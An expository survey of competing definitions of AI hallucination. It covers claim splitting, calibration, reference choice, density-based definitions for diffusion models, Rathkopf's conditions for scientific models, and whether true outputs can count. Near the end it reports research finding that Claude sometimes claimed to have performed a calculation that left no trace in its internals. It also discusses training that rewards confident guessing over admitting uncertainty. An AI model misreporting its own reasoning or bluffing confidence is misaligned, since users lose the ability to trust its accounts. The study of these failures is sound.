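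The splitter is usually a language model, which can make its own errors. It may correct a mistake while paraphrasing, turning "exceeded expectations" into "missed expectations", and the checker will then approve a claim that the output never made. The instructions in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* therefore require the splitter to copy claims word for word. Splitting too finely can create nonsense. The worked example in *CLATTER* (2025) breaks "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, including "the doors are paint". Splitting can also lose content. The rules in *CREDENCE* (2026) divide "A because B" into A and B. Under these rules, "Revenue fell short because of supply-chain disruptions" becomes two claims, that revenue fell short and that there were supply-chain disruptions. Both may be true, but the claim that the disruptions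 caused the shortfall goes unchecked.

The splitter should keep hedges because, as Liu and colleagues insist, "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. If an analyst's assistant writes that TechCorp will probably miss its target and the splitter drops "probably", a reasonable forecast becomes a flat assertion. That assertion would then count as a hallucination if TechCorp met its target. The rules in *CREDENCE* guard against the same error by requiring the splitter to keep words such as "alleged" and "suggested" and forbidding it to turn a reported intention into an event.

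If the hedge is kept, we still have to decide how to judge it. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a claim about a probability and exclude it from their framework unless it is precise enough to be falsifiable, like "X is 70% likely". Even then, a single outcome can hardly refute the claim, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. The exclusion also means that a model that put "probably" in front of every sentence would almost never hallucinate by this definition.

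### Wrong beliefs, bad plans and bad incentives

Liu and colleagues do not want "hallucination" to cover every failure. They distinguish wrong beliefs about the world from planning errors, in which the system has the facts right but chooses badly, and from incentive errors, in which it may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. They reserve the word for wrong beliefs. On the payment page, an agent that invents a Submit button has a wrong belief. An agent that correctly lists both buttons and clicks "Confirm Payment" before filling in the card number has planned badly. (For agents they add failures to follow instructions, where the beliefs are right and the system ignores the goal.)

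The definition distinguishes hallucinations from planning errors well, since a bad plan need not include a false claim, but it does not distinguish false claims caused by wrong beliefs from those caused by bad incentives. If a model's internal state favours the right answer but the model states a wrong one because training rewarded confident guesses, the formula still counts the output as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate through overconfidence. The formula covers what an output asserts, so finding out whether a wrong belief lies behind the assertion takes evidence from inside the model or from its behaviour across many questions.

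### Three objections

Some researchers think hallucination is really a problem of calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that later scoring rewards a guess over "I don't know". Their argument concerns why models produce such errors rather than how to define hallucination, a question they explicitly side-step. For their mathematics, they count a plausible output as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, which is very close to Liu and colleagues' condition.

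Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident error. They do not count "I'm not sure, but maybe Murakami" as one, because the hedge shows the reader that the answer needs checking. Only 35% of the papers they audited defined the term this way, although 23 of the 24 authors they surveyed thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) similarly criticizes definitions that depend only on a reference, because they give the same label to a hedged falsehood that the reader discounts and a confident one that the reader acts on.

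Kim and colleagues' labels are awkward for judging a single answer, however, because they apply to the question rather than to each answer. The researchers put each question in several equivalent wordings. If no wording gets the right answer but at least one gets an expression of uncertainty, they do not count the case as hallucination. A user could therefore receive a confident falsehood that this scheme does not count as hallucination, because a rephrased question would have drawn "I don't know".

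Liu and colleagues use the web page example to answer the calibration view. Suppose that the page does have a Submit button, but the agent's internal picture of the page leaves it out. A well-calibrated agent will report that it is unsure how to proceed, so it asserts nothing false but still fails the task. Calibration is therefore not enough to make an agent useful. It may still prevent hallucination, though, since the cautious agent has not hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' own definition.

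A second objection is that models hallucinate because they lack access to information, and that the cure is retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval helps a great deal, because it enlarges V. It works best when W consists of separate facts that somebody has written down. But a model can misread the documents it is given. In their TechCorp example, the model had the whole article and still reversed its main point. A model can also handle a conflict between documents badly, and there may be no document that answers a question such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

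The third objection is that summaries, factual answers and web agents have separate tests and remedies, and engineers have made progress on each without a shared definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a shared structure helps predict which remedies will transfer. For example, retrieval should do little for a model that has to track a running program, because the truth there is in the program's current state. A model can also become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about the world, because the two tests use different references. Their paper offers these explanations without testing them, but *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark of simulated settings in which a tester can vary what the model sees while keeping the truth fixed.

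Van Deemter would give the objection more weight, since he holds that truthfulness cannot mean the same thing in every task. The two positions are compatible if the unified definition leaves some parts for each task to specify. Two laboratories that specify those parts differently still cannot compare their hallucination rates, but they can see why. The definition does not cover omissions, because it applies only to the claims an output makes. A summary that gave TechCorp's revenue but left out the missed target would pass. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that does not mention an approaching hurricane. Every sentence in it may be true, but listeners will still conclude that no hurricane is coming.

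Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Testers still have to choose how to extract claims, and hedged or ambiguous claims may need their own rules. The conflict policy can be subjective when respectable sources disagree. For open questions nobody has a complete W, so a tester has to use a bounded and dated substitute, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures consistency with the chosen reference rather than truth. If the snapshot contains a mistake, a model asked about that point has to repeat the mistake to pass.

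### One sentence, four references

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) checks outputs against the model's training data. It gives the example of a model that names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics because its training data end in September 2023, before the Paris Games of 2024. The table checks the claim "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo" against four references. The document and the simulated office are invented for the comparison, and in each row the conflict policy gives the named reference priority over everything else.

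| Reference | What it contains | Value of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source document | An article about Tokyo hotels that never mentions the Olympics | Unknown | Extrinsic hallucination for Ji and colleagues; not a hallucination for Liu and colleagues |
| The world in December 2026 | Paris hosted the Summer Games in 2024 | False | Hallucination for Liu and colleagues; a factual error but not a hallucination for Bang and colleagues |
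| The training data | Text up to September 2023, with Tokyo as the latest host | True | Not a hallucination |
| A simulated environment | An office whose calendar reads May 2013 and whose records end with the London Games of 2012 | False | Hallucination for Liu and colleagues, as "Paris" would also be |

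## Departing from the training data versus misrepresenting the subject

A sentence about the Olympics makes a claim, so readers can check it against a document, the training data or the world. An image of a hand that a diffusion model generates from random noise makes no obvious claim, and neither does a list of atomic coordinates. Engineers who study such outputs usually ask whether they resemble the training data, while scientists usually want to know whether they accurately represent the hand or molecule that the data describe. The two standards give the same result for most outputs but can give different results for discoveries, which may look unlike anything in the data.

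### Hallucination as low density

The data-based standard has an exact form, which comes from Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. Let q(x) be the probability density of the real data at an output x. It is high where real examples crowd together and close to zero where they almost never occur. The set of hallucinations is

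H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) ≤ ε}

where ε is zero or a vanishingly small number. (Aithal and colleagues write "<", but a density is never below zero, so with ε = 0 only "≤" picks out anything.)

This definition does not make every new picture a hallucination, because q describes the whole population that the training examples came from. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, divide the outputs that are not hallucinations into memorised ones, which lie very close to a training example, and generalised ones, which do not. They trained models on pictures of chessboards, which have about 10⁴⁴ valid positions. A program checked each generated position, and those that were legal but not in the training set counted as generalised.

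Aithal and colleagues made some of their own data so that they would know q exactly. In one set, each small black-and-white image has three columns. A triangle can appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with a 50% chance. No image in the set can therefore repeat a shape, but about 5% of the images generated by a diffusion model trained on it did.

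To find the cause, they trained a model on single numbers. They drew 50,000 training numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value such as 1.5 practically never occurred. They then drew 100 million samples from the trained model, and some fell in the gaps between the curves.

A diffusion model removes noise by following the score function, s(x) = ∇ log q(x), which is the slope of the logarithm of the density and points towards more probable values. At each step, the model uses the score for data with that step's amount of noise. For these bell curves without noise, the score is about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51, so it pushes a sample strongly towards 1 or 2. A neural network has trouble learning such an abrupt jump and learns a more gradual change instead. The learned push is therefore weak near the middle, and a sample there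 may still be in the gap after the last step.

Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the clusters in the data. It stopped when they replaced the network with the true score function. It became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps between clusters. In a test with 25 clusters in a square grid, the interpolated samples fell only between nearest neighbouring clusters.

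They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it produced had missing fingers or as many as eight. The link to mode interpolation is weaker here, since simply averaging two photographs pixel by pixel would give a blur rather than a six-fingered hand. The researchers argue by analogy with the shapes, for which they found the blending inside the network, where images with two squares lay between two groups of normal images.

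*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) offers another explanation for wrong numbers of limbs. Late in the process, the network computes each small patch of the image from its immediate surroundings, so it generates one finger without accounting for how many others there are. A formula based largely on this assumption closely predicted the individual outputs of small trained models, with a median r² of about 0.95. Both explanations may be right, since each assumes the network has learned the score imperfectly.

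### A filter, and what it would throw away

At each denoising step, the network's noise estimate implies a prediction of the final image. For most outputs this prediction settles towards the end, but for samples stuck between clusters it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues therefore measure the prediction's variance over a range of steps and discard outputs whose variance exceeds a threshold. The table gives their results.

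| Data | Hallucinations removed | Good outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

At these rates, if 5% of 7,500 shape images contain a repeated shape, the filter removes about 356 of those 375 images, but also about 356 good ones.

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2026) argues that a filter that removes unusual outputs risks removing discoveries. A sample between known clusters may be a mistake, or it may be a structure that nobody has recorded yet. Losing such discoveries matters more than losing good outputs at random, which scientists can often easily replace by generating more.

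Work on where new images come from supports this worry. Kamb and Ganguli explain that a model with the exact score of its training set could only reproduce training examples, so anything new in its output comes from imperfect learning. (In the experiment with single numbers, the true score was instead that of the whole population, which the researchers knew only because they had invented it.) Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows how a smoothed score can fill in the space between training examples. The filled-in points are correct if the real data form a continuous line, but they are hallucinations if the data form separate clusters. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that small changes to a popular network design led to very different kinds of new images, many of them highly unrealistic.

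*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that not all mode interpolation is hallucination. It cites work in which researchers deliberately steered a model to blend attributes in ways not found in its training data.

Rathkopf's objection counts more against the filter than against the definition. If q covers every real molecule, including unrecorded ones, then a newly found molecule has a density above zero and is not a hallucination when ε is zero. But nobody knows that q, so the filter uses only the variance of the model's guesses, which may be high for a correct output of an unfamiliar kind.

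The definition is also hard to apply. Nobody can compute the density of real photographs at a given picture of a hand, so Aithal and colleagues sorted the pictures by counting fingers. Bhosale and colleagues used the rules of chess. Both groups applied a data-based definition using what they already knew about the subject.

### Rathkopf's three conditions

More fundamentally, Rathkopf argues that agreement with the data is the wrong goal for science. In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data, which reflect the instruments and procedures that produced them, from the phenomena that scientists collect data to learn about. Rathkopf calls the phenomenon under study the "target phenomenon" and judges outputs by whether they support correct inferences about it.

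An output can closely resemble the training data and still be wrong about its subject. For example, *RODS* (2025) mentions that a medical imaging model trained mainly on healthy people may erase a patient's tumour. Someone defending the density definition could reply that the relevant density is that of scans given this patient's measurements, which would be low for a scan without the tumour. This is a good repair, but it makes the definition depend on the particular patient.

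For Rathkopf, an output of a generative model used in science is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

1. It misrepresents the target phenomenon under the standard interpretation of outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is not strategic, meaning that nobody introduced it on purpose to make a problem easier.
3. The model's generative activity produced the misrepresentation, rather than passing it on from the training data or from the input.

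Whether an output meets the first condition depends on how a scientific community interprets it. Biologists read a structure from AlphaFold 3 as the shape of a molecule, so a neat fold misrepresents a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Each forecast from the weather model SEEDS represents one way the weather might turn out, so it misrepresents the weather only if it is physically impossible.

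Rathkopf's example from outside science is a website, These Cats Do Not Exist, which shows realistic pictures from a model trained on photographs of cats. People normally assume that a photograph shows a particular animal at a particular time and place. Interpreted that way, the generated pictures are misrepresentations, even though they are typical of the training data and accurately show what cats look like. A viewer who knows which pictures are generated need not be misled, but the pictures are still misrepresentations because the definition doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Similarly, an optical illusion is still an illusion to someone who knows how it works.

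If viewers take generated pictures of cats to show particular animals, a cat with five legs is no more a misrepresentation than one with four, since neither cat exists. The five-legged cat is a misrepresentation only if they take the picture to show what a cat could look like. We can therefore apply the first condition clearly only where people agree on how to read the output, which they do more often in structural biology than on the web.

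The second condition excludes idealisations. A physicist who leaves out air resistance when calculating the path of a ball deliberately misrepresents its flight and allows for this when using the result. The third condition excludes errors inherited from the training data. If someone mislabelled a training example and the model reproduces the label, the output is wrong but is not a hallucination.

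### Four hard cases

| Output | Density definition | Rathkopf's definition |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture of a real six-fingered hand | Hallucination if q covers only five-fingered hands; otherwise it depends on ε | Not a hallucination |
| An error copied from the training data | Not a hallucination if the error is common enough in the data | Not a hallucination |
| A new molecule that chemists later find to be real | Hallucination if q covers only known kinds of molecule | Not a hallucination |
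| A scan from which the model has erased a tumour | Not a hallucination if q describes mostly healthy scans | Hallucination |

The first case is harder than it appears in the table. Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, so a model's mistake and an accurate picture of such a hand could match pixel for pixel. The density definition has to treat the two pictures alike. Rathkopf's definition can separate them, but only with information from outside the picture. If a program is sharpening a blurred photograph, whether six fingers are a mistake depends on how many the photographed hand had. If the picture is only meant to show what a human hand can look like, six fingers are acceptable.

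Neither definition counts the copied error as a hallucination. The density definition excludes it because it is common in the training data, and Rathkopf's excludes it because the model did not create it. The error still misleads a user who relies on the output, so a test based on either definition will miss some errors that users need to know about.

Rathkopf's definition classifies the molecule better than the variance filter does, but it can't be applied quickly, because a chemist may have to make the molecule first. The filter gives an answer immediately. A laboratory could reasonably use high variance to decide which outputs to examine first, and discard high-variance outputs only when it is looking for more examples of a familiar kind.

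### Tracing errors to the training data

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, counts errors copied from the training data as hallucinations. It has 10,923 prompts in nine areas, and it marks as a hallucination any claim in an answer that disagrees with established knowledge or with the text the user supplied. Even the best of the 14 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, made many errors. GPT-4's hallucination score ranged from 4% to 86% across tasks that called for an answer.

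They then traced some of the errors to the text the models had learned from and sorted them into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still gave a wrong answer.
- Type B: the training data contained the wrong fact, or contained a fact that the model took out of context.
- Type C: the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the wrong one.

An error can both depart from the training data and misrepresent its subject. The web contains accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false ones that he was born in Kenya, so if a model trained on both outputs that he was born in Kenya, it contradicts the accurate reports and misrepresents Obama.

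When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the training data commonly included a Wikipedia article with the right one. When asked about a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, some models described one, although Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The two names in such invented meetings rarely appeared together in any training document, so the models were unlikely to have copied the story.

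The result was different for software packages. Models asked to write Python programs sometimes imported packages that are not in the public index. Of 29 such names from Llama 3 70B, 21 appeared in C4, a large collection of web text. The web pages were not necessarily wrong, since some names belonged to a file inside one person's project and others to a package that its makers had since withdrawn.

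These packages are hard to classify under Rathkopf's third condition. The name came from the data, but the model used it where it did not apply, so the error was partly inherited and partly the model's own. Rathkopf grants that training shapes everything a model does. The distinction between inherited errors and the model's own is clear for a mislabelled example, but much less clear for a true statement that a model has applied in the wrong setting.

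The tracing is uncertain. Only OLMo, among the models whose package names the researchers traced, had public training data, so they used C4 and another public collection as substitutes for the other models' data. Even finding a name in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it from there.

Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark judges hallucination against the training data, so it does not count a copied error as a hallucination if any part of those data supports it. They chose this reference for practical reasons, because judging factuality requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or controversial, whereas consistency with the training data depends only on what the model had access to.

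In practice they cannot inspect most models' training data either. They write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that developers of advanced models train on it, and mark answers against the same pages. A model that repeated a mistake from another website in its training data would be marked wrong, even though it had not hallucinated by their definition. In another task, they ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and count any details the model supplies as hallucination.

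On the short Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o (2024) declined to answer 4% of the time and got 45% of its answers wrong. The largest Llama 3.1 model (also 2024) declined 57% of the time and got 27% of its answers wrong. The test counts refusals as a separate kind of failure because it assumes the models saw the answers in training.

### Whether such models must sometimes hallucinate

Rathkopf gives two arguments that generative models will always produce some hallucinations, aimed at models that generate a whole structure at once. (Other researchers have inevitability results for language models.)

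One argument is that some output spaces are too large for any realistic training set to show which parts correspond to real possibilities. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of 100 amino acids. A model that goes beyond its examples has to generate outputs in regions where the training data provide little information, and some of those outputs will be wrong.

A large range of possible outputs does not by itself establish this. A program that prints random 130-digit even numbers has an enormous range of outputs but never prints an odd number, because a simple rule covers them all. The argument also requires the premise that either the data do not determine the rule or the model fails to learn it.

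Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a result of this kind for language models under an explicit assumption. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that U statements are missing from the training data, and that each missing statement is equally likely to be true. Each missing statement then has at most a K/U chance of being true, so if true statements are rare, almost everything new that the model produces will be false. But this assumes that the training data don't help distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, whereas a model that has learned some chemistry can do so better than chance.

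Rathkopf's other argument is geometric. Real data tend to lie on thin surfaces, called manifolds, within a much larger space of possible outputs. When the data lie on several separate surfaces, a model that interpolates will sometimes produce points between them.

For some older kinds of generative model, there is a rigorous version of this. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders turn one connected cloud of random noise into outputs by a continuous function. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) notes that the outputs must then be connected too, so some have to fall between the surfaces. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate how steep the function would have to be to avoid this. To reproduce two equally common bell curves of width σ at a distance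 D from each other, its steepness L, meaning the most that the output can change per unit of change in the noise, must satisfy

L ≥ σ · exp(D² / 8σ²)

In the experiment with single numbers, neighbouring clusters have σ = 0.05 and D = 1, so L would have to be at least 2.6 × 10²⁰, which is far larger than in any practical network.

The argument is weaker for diffusion models, which Rathkopf goes on to discuss. These models produce an output in many small steps, and in experiments by Salmona and colleagues they seemed able to reproduce separate clusters without an especially steep network. However, Bhosale and colleagues prove that a diffusion model's density stays above zero outside the region of the real data, because each step adds random noise that could in principle move a sample anywhere.

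The geometric argument is also in tension with Rathkopf's own definition. The argument shows that some outputs will fall away from the data, but Rathkopf objected to the density definition because such outputs may be discoveries. To conclude that some are hallucinations, we also have to assume that at least some points between the surfaces are wrong about the target phenomenon. That is very plausible for proteins and hands, but it depends on facts about them, not on the geometry.

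A proof that the probability of error is above zero also does not show whether errors are common or extremely rare. Bhosale and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 pictures of playing cards, generated 15,000 more, discarded those that broke the rules for drawing a card, added the rest to the training set and started again. After six rounds, the share of invalid pictures had fallen from 8.0% to 1.1%.

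## Whether a true output can be a hallucination

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a private person whose date of birth appears nowhere in its training data. The chatbot answers "10 September" without hedging, and the date is correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from which this example is adapted, puts the chance of such a guess being right at 1 in 365. Researchers would disagree about whether the chatbot hallucinated, because some definitions depend on whether the answer is true and others on where it came from.

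### Requiring the answer to be false

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", so a birthday that the model guessed correctly by luck is not one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, similarly describes them as "plausible yet incorrect statements". Rathkopf's definition for scientific models also excludes the lucky guess, because an accurate output does not misrepresent its subject.

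This definition suits people who only have to act on the answer. If a shop sends the stranger a birthday card, the card arrives on the right day no matter how the model came up with the date. The definition is also easy to apply when someone can look up the fact.

The definition works less well once the shop asks about more customers. If the model guesses a birthday for each of 365 strangers, it will get about one right. The definition then counts about 364 hallucinations and one success, even though the model was guessing every time. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. If one of them had been right, the definition would not have counted it as a hallucination, although a user who saw only the three dates would have had no reason to prefer it.

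Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations as the result of guessing when uncertain. Guessing also produces correct answers, which their definition of hallucination excludes. The explanation and the definition are still consistent, because a cause can have more than one effect. But an engineer who wants to stop the guessing has to count the correct guesses too, and OpenAI sorts answers into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, which groups correct guesses with the other accurate responses.

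### Requiring support from the source

Now suppose the user pastes in a short biography of the stranger that gives no date of birth and asks for a summary. The summary includes "born on 10 September". Maynez and colleagues would call this a factual hallucination, because it is true but the document does not support it. Under a 2023 definition by Dziri and colleagues, which Šekrst reports, a response is a hallucination if the source material cannot fully verify it, even if parts of it happen to match the real world.

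Maynez and colleagues accepted hallucinations that improve a summary and are true, given the document and background knowledge. A good sports report, for example, draws on the writer's understanding of the game. They also examined the BBC journalists' own summaries and found that 76.9% contained something that the article did not support. These summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which often include details that the rest of the article leaves out.

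Two studies of the same collection of BBC articles seem to disagree about how often unsupported material is true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. A year later, in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung found that about half were true. They took 800 summaries generated by BART, a pretrained language model, and labelled the 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in them.

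| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misuses material from the article | 55 | 1.9% |

One article, about a plan to distribute asylum seekers among EU countries, mentioned a "Mr Juncker", whom BART's summary called "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Neither the title nor the first name was in the article, but both were correct, and readers who do not follow European politics need them. Cao and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop treating all hallucinations alike.

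The two results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged each summary as a whole, and a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. One summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith correctly gives the year of the election as 2016, which the article doesn't mention. But it also calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which makes the whole summary false, so the correct year isn't counted. Cao and colleagues would have labelled the name and the year separately.

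This can make a large difference. If each unsupported entity has an independent 50% chance of being true, a summary with three of them has only a one in eight chance of being entirely true. In the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested, 73.1% of summaries contained a hallucination, and about one in nine of those summaries was still entirely true.

The systems differed too, and BART may have known more. Cao and colleagues' figure also covers only entities, so it could miss an invented motive or action. When the annotators found nothing online to confirm or refute an entity, they put it in the "not shown to be true" group. They would have put the correct guess of the stranger's birthday there as well if the date were in no public record.

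Later studies have kept the distinction between true and false additions. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the label "benign" for content that the source doesn't support but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and that a reader would accept or welcome. They had 11 people annotate summaries by ten models, choosing hard cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the hallucination rates were high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate. When the researchers also counted doubtful and benign cases, its rate rose to 84%, the joint seventh-lowest. A model that adds a lot of true background can therefore look much worse under a standard that counts every addition.

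People find "benign" hard to apply, however. In *FaithBench*, agreement between annotators was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for cases that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted, but it was low for benign and doubtful ones. Cao and colleagues' annotators did agree closely about entities, scoring 0.81 on a similar measure.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the science news collection, one of five they used, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source. The disadvantage disappeared when they checked the same claims against outside knowledge. They argue that people more often add true context on purpose, while models more often fabricate. The scores fit this explanation, but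 they measure only whether the additions are true, so the writers' intentions are inferred.

Requiring support from the source makes most sense where readers need to know where a statement came from. For example, hospitals use dates of birth to match patients with their records. If a model summarizes a record and adds a date of birth that the record doesn't contain, a clerk will assume it came from the record and may use it to confirm that two files belong to the same person. Even if the date is correct, the clerk is relying on information that nobody verified.

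The birthday is not a hallucination under the unified definition by Liu and colleagues. If the reference is the biography, and no rule requires treating it as complete, the claim is "unknown" rather than false. If the reference is the official register of births, the claim is true. The definition does count a true statement as a hallucination when it contradicts the chosen reference, as the reply about Sherlock Holmes contradicts its passage.

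### Counting every output

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote that hallucination is in some sense "all LLMs do" and called the models "dream machines" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2023). He wrote that a prompt starts a dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents steers it, and the result is usually useful. People call it hallucination only when the result is factually incorrect. On this view, both the lucky birthday and a correct answer to the question of when Albert Einstein was born are hallucinations.

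Karpathy was describing the bare language model. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* quotes him as saying that such a model is "100% dreaming", whereas a search engine, which can only return what already exists, is "0% dreaming". He distinguished the bare model from an assistant built around it, which can also look things up, use tools and check its own answers. He agreed that hallucination is a problem in assistants.

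Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a related but narrower remark in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. The remark, that all computer-generated "creativity is hallucination, to some extent", is hedged and limited to creativity. Kambhampati's main point was that nobody can guarantee that what a model generates is factual, so developers should combine models with separate verifiers.

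A column in the trade magazine KMWorld, *On Chat AI and BS*, compares a language model to a person in the desert who constantly hallucinates oases, "except sometimes there happen to be oases there". The comparison fits the birthday example well. It is less convincing for chatbots' answers in general because, as the column acknowledges, most of them are true. If the oases the person reported were usually real, we would suspect that the person could see them.

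The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater also put true and false outputs in one category, which they call bullshit rather than hallucination. The abstract of their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reprinted in a Language Log post of the same title, describes the models as "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar tries to lead people away from the truth, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Bullshit therefore "need not be false". Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit, even when their outputs are true.

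Critics reply that indifference to truth is not enough to make something bullshit. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter also has an ulterior motive, and that the concept collapses without one. Someone rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is hardly bullshitting. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, in Springer Nature Communities, similarly objects that Hicks and colleagues apply the concept to a system that is not an agent.

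Hicks and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that a rock doesn't care about the truth either, but answer that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like sincere assertion. That answer doesn't distinguish the chatbot from the actor, whose lines also look like assertions. The actor escapes the charge of bullshit because the audience knows it is watching a play. The charge is therefore more plausible against people who pass off a chatbot's text as their own considered statement. Mark Liberman, who wrote the *Language Log* post, suggests something similar with the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

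Calling every output a dream, or bullshit, usefully warns newcomers that confident wording is no sign that an answer is true. But a label that applies to every output can't help anyone decide which answers to check first, so we need another term to distinguish the stranger's birthday from Einstein's.

### Known and unknown names inside the network

The claim that the process is always the same is partly about how networks work, so researchers can test it. The sampling step is the same for every token, but the computation that produces the probabilities may differ between questions.

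Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such differences with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, with only a few active at a time. Some patterns indicated whether the model recognised the person or thing in a question. Changing these patterns could make the model refuse questions about familiar things, or invent facts about unfamiliar things when it would otherwise have declined to answer. This shows that the patterns help cause the behaviour.

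Ferrando and colleagues trained the tool on a model that had only been pretrained, but the patterns also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training reused an existing mechanism. Their preliminary analysis of the mechanism found that the patterns interfere with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the answer begins.

Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude similarly found that the model declined to answer by default and that familiar names switched this refusal off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, plays, the model declined to answer. When they activated the patterns for a known answer, it replied that he plays chess. The mechanism sometimes failed without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that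 other people had written. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written.

The same researchers could see the intermediate steps inside the network when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64. When it had to work out the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. They called this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense. Hicks and colleagues apply that word to everything a chatbot writes, but these researchers use it only for some of a model's answers.

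Recalling Einstein's birthday and inventing a stranger's are therefore different processes in at least some models. But the same reasoning supports Karpathy's view when we compare a lucky guess with an unlucky one. If the stranger had been born on 11 September, and nothing in the training data or the question reflected it, the network would have done the same computation and the answer would have been wrong. Examining the network could not distinguish the two cases, so any name for what the model did must apply to both.

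Scott Alexander proposes the word "guess" instead in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published in March 2026. Students who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will usually guess. They could also write "John Smith" whenever a question asks for a name, and very occasionally gain a point, but they would be ashamed to. Alexander argues that language models have no shame, so they guess even when the odds are tiny. "Guess" suits the birthday better than "hallucination" because a guess can be right.

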